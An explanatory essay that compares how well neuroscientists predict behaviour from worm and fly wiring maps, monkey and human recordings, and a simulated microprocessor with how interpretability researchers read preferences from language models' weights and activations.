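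AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare a model's weights to DNA. They argue that it is very hard to predict a person's behaviour from a DNA sequence, and that engineers know even less about how weights relate to behaviour. In the supplement *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be.

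They do praise one success. The research lab Transluce examined a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that claimed 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, and found strong activity in units associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these units, the model gave the right answer.

The same supplement argues that neuroscientists know more about brains than AI researchers know about their models, despite having much less complete data. If so, one might expect neuroscientists to have a better record of predicting behaviour.

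### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. The map was by far the most complete wiring diagram of any animal's nervous system, though *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that it had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well such a map predicts the signals between neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to light and glow when active. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron at a time and recorded the responses of the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable connection in 6% of the measured pairs.

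They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram, estimating the sign of each connection (whether it excites or inhibits) from gene activity. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but across all pairs the predictions were worse than assuming that every pair had the average response. When the researchers instead chose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, using only connections in the diagram, the fit improved but was still poor.

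One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no connection with. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. In mutant worms that lack much of this chemical signalling, three of those neuron types responded less or not at all. The wiring diagram also predicted signals somewhat better in the mutants than in normal worms.

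Randi and colleagues predicted which neurons would be active together without stimulation, and did so better from their measured signals than from the wiring, so the interventions supplied information that the wiring map lacked. However, the worms were immobile and less active than normal ones, and the response to the same stimulation could vary in size and even in sign.

Two newer studies also compared simulated worms with these measurements. In *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, the groups of neurons in a simulation differed from those in the measured signals, perhaps partly because the simulation left out the drifting chemicals. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the simulated neurons for moving forward settled at higher activity without a stimulus than those for reversing. Another team had also found a bias towards moving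 forward.

A language model's weights, its input and the code that runs it determine every activation, apart from any random numbers used to choose the next word. Models have nothing like the worm's drifting chemicals, so they lack one cause of the worm map's poor predictions, but researchers still have to interpret the complete record.

### A fly that tastes sugar

Predictions have been much more successful for a larger brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain using a map with some 50 million connections. They used the same simple equations for every neuron:

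dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀))/T

dg/dt = −g/τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is its input. The voltage responds over about T = 20 milliseconds, while the input fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds. Whenever a connected neuron fires, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse (point of contact) between the two, or falls by that much if the connection is inhibitory. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and v returns to −52.

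For example, if an excitatory neuron with 100 synapses onto another one fires, g jumps by 27.5 millivolts. But g fades before the voltage can rise that far, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts and the second neuron doesn't fire. If two such neurons fire together, the voltage rises by about 8.7 millivolts, which is more than the 7 needed to make the second neuron fire. The 0.275 millivolts per synapse was the only number that Shiu and colleagues were free to choose. The others came from earlier studies.

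When a hungry fly tastes something sweet, it extends its proboscis, the feeding tube on its head. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest part of the tube. When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, MN9 fired every time. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

The team then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. The simulation had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of those did cause movement. The simulation was correct for 95% of the types, but predicting "no movement" every time would have been correct for 87%. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment.

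One prediction went against earlier behavioural work, which had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The simulation predicted that these neurons would instead discourage feeding but, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, wouldn't stop a fly from accepting strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Researchers had therefore used a wiring diagram to predict something close to a preference.

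The simulation also has large gaps. It treats all neurons alike, keeps them silent until something stimulates them, and leaves out chemicals that drift between neurons and internal states such as hunger. It failed on a neuron type called Usnea, which probably works by releasing such a chemical. It also failed on an inhibitory type called Phantom, because inhibiting a neuron that is already silent does nothing. Hunger changes how a fly's sugar-sensing neurons respond, so no one can predict from the wiring alone whether a particular fly will eat.

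Language models pose a similar problem. Gemma's preferences changed when it played the mathematician who dislikes creative writing instead of the default assistant, though its weights stayed the same. The change came from the prompt, and researchers could record the prompt's effect on every activation, but they can't record a hungry fly's brain as completely.

### New maps and a warning

In September 2026, biologists published a map of the wiring in an adult male fly's brain and nerve cord. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes it as the first such map for an adult male of any animal. The map contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, and biologists can compare it with the existing map of a female brain. Another map traces the paths from taste to movement in flies. The Transmitter's *Fly taste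 connectome traces paths from sensation to action* (2026) calls it a source of testable hypotheses about feeding, which is a more modest claim than saying it has successfully predicted feeding.

Researchers have also begun to connect these maps to simulated bodies. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a model, presented in November 2026, that links a fly's wiring to 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles. When the researchers prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord were active in patterns like those in living flies. Activating the same neurons while it walked forward made it turn.

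The match with real neural activity is better evidence than realistic walking would be. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly, and trained a neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked realistically even though worms have no legs, because the trained network could generate most of the walking. A flexible enough probe on a language model could mislead researchers in the same way, by computing a preference that the model doesn't represent.

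A 2026 review, *Connectomes*, concludes that wiring is necessary but not sufficient for simulating a brain, because researchers have to assume how the neurons behave and a simulation usually covers only one state of the brain. Other data can partly make up for this. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes a simulation of several connected areas of the neocortex that recreated five laboratory experiments with a single set of parameters. The simulation still needed artificial input to replace the rest of the brain, and reproducing known results is easier than predicting new ones.

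### Value in monkey and human brains

None of these maps covers an animal that makes choices as complex as a monkey's, but neuroscientists can study preferences without a map. In *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys two kinds of juice in varying amounts. For example, if a monkey chose one drop of juice A as often as three drops of B, a drop of A was worth three drops of B to that monkey.

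Researchers recorded individual neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices. Some neurons became more or less active in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer. Others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, or which juice it was. The neurons' activity didn't depend on where the juices appeared on the screen or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose.

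Padoa-Schioppa and Assad calculated these values from the monkeys' own choices, much as researchers fit a model's utilities before training a probe. Their recordings have the same limitation as a probe, since a neuron can track value without affecting the choice. In 2020, Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues addressed this by electrically stimulating the same region. A weak current raised the value of particular offers and shifted choices in a predictable direction, while a strong one made choices more erratic.

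Researchers have also predicted human choices from brain scans made while people weren't choosing. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices* (2014), Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel scanned people's brains while showing them pictures of snack foods, and later had them choose between foods. A statistical model based on the scans predicted choices between foods that hadn't been used to fit it, and choices by new groups of people. The predictions were better than chance, but the researchers present them as evidence that the approach is feasible, not as a practical tool.

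This design closely resembles that of Gilg and colleagues, who recorded Gemma's activations on one task at a time and then predicted its choices between tasks, but the measurements differ greatly. A brain scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point, and takes a second or more to make each image. Gilg and colleagues had the exact value of every number in the residual stream for each token.

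### A chip with nothing hidden

Even complete access to a system may not be enough to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They simulated all of its roughly 3,500 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. This gave them a perfect recording of every transistor, and they also had the full wiring diagram. They could check their conclusions because engineers already knew how the chip worked.

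"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports that removing one transistor at a time from a simulated chip identified some that were necessary for only one game. A neuroscientist might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", but it performs a simple operation that the other games happen not to need in the same way. The activity of other transistors varied with the brightness of the screen, although they had no special role in producing the image. The methods found real structure, such as signals related to the chip's clock, but they didn't reveal how the chip fetches instructions, stores numbers and adds them up.

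Jonas and Kording could still predict what the chip would do next by running the simulation. This is also why the fly results are a poor guide to what interpretability can achieve. Shiu and colleagues had to build an approximate copy of a brain and check whether it behaved like the original, but anyone with a language model's weights already has an exact copy. The hard part is predicting a model's choice without running the copy on it. A list of the transistors needed for Donkey Kong would be little help in predicting how the chip would run a fourth game.

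Interpretability researchers use many of the same methods, including deletion and correlation, so they could make the same mistakes. For example, the "value neurons" that a model needed for mathematics may have nothing to do with reward. But the analogy is limited, because engineers designed the chip so that almost every part matters, whereas a trained network has a lot of redundancy. Jonas and Kording also didn't test whether their readouts predicted the chip's behaviour in new games, while preference probes have passed a similar test on new tasks and topics.

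Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described several other obstacles in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Researchers often don't know what to look for. Nanda once found that a small network did modular addition using trigonometry, which nobody had expected. A model also uses many rules of thumb at once. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it may recall the fact but also favour "basketball" because the name "Jordan" appears or the sport is common. For questions such as whether a model is lying, researchers often have no correct answer to check against.

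### What each kind of access allows

Nanda nevertheless thinks that researchers who study language models have big advantages over neuroscientists, especially the ability to change one thing and keep everything else exactly the same. The worm and fly experiments show that neuroscientists can also intervene, but they have to average over many animals because no two are identical.

| | Brains | Language models |
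|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the record | Full wiring for a few small animals, without the drifting chemicals. Only partial or blurred recordings of activity in monkeys and people | Every weight and every activation |
| Exact copying | Impossible, even between genetically identical worms | Takes as long as copying a file |
| Repeated runs | The brain changes between trials | The same input gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences |
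| Interventions | Light, electricity, drugs and genetic changes, often with side effects | Any number, by any amount, and fully reversible |
| Training history | Mostly lost, both for evolution and for an individual's experience | Developers can keep all the data and intermediate versions, but rarely publish them |
| Scale | 302 neurons in a worm, over 100,000 in a fly and about 86 billion in a person | 27 billion weights in Gemma-3-27B, and more in the largest models |

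Language models are hard to analyse because researchers have to find the relevant numbers among billions. A human brain would still be harder to analyse with the same access. A weight is more comparable to a synapse than to a neuron, and a person has far more synapses than Gemma has weights.

Researchers have used complete recordings of activations to build probes that can predict a model's choices on new tasks. They have also used exact copies and repeated runs. Berg and Kaiser replayed identical transcripts with and without steering, and Shenoy and colleagues trained their introspection adapter on hundreds of versions of one Llama model. Neither experiment would be possible with animals. Researchers have also controlled Gemma's choices through interventions, but they have learned more about how the model responds to intervention than about what it will do without it.

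The weights themselves have contributed much less, mainly by showing what fine-tuning changed. Transformer weights are a more complete record than any wiring diagram of a brain, yet no study of a language model's preferences has produced a result like the one for Ir94e. In that case, researchers traced a specific mechanism and correctly predicted a preference contrary to what earlier behaviour had suggested.

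Training histories are perhaps the least used advantage that models offer over brains. Researchers could train many small models on slightly different data and write down which preferences they expect before measuring them. Nobody can do this for the human taste for ice cream, because evolution ran only once. The experiment would directly test how far Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a training process doesn't reveal the preferences it will produce.
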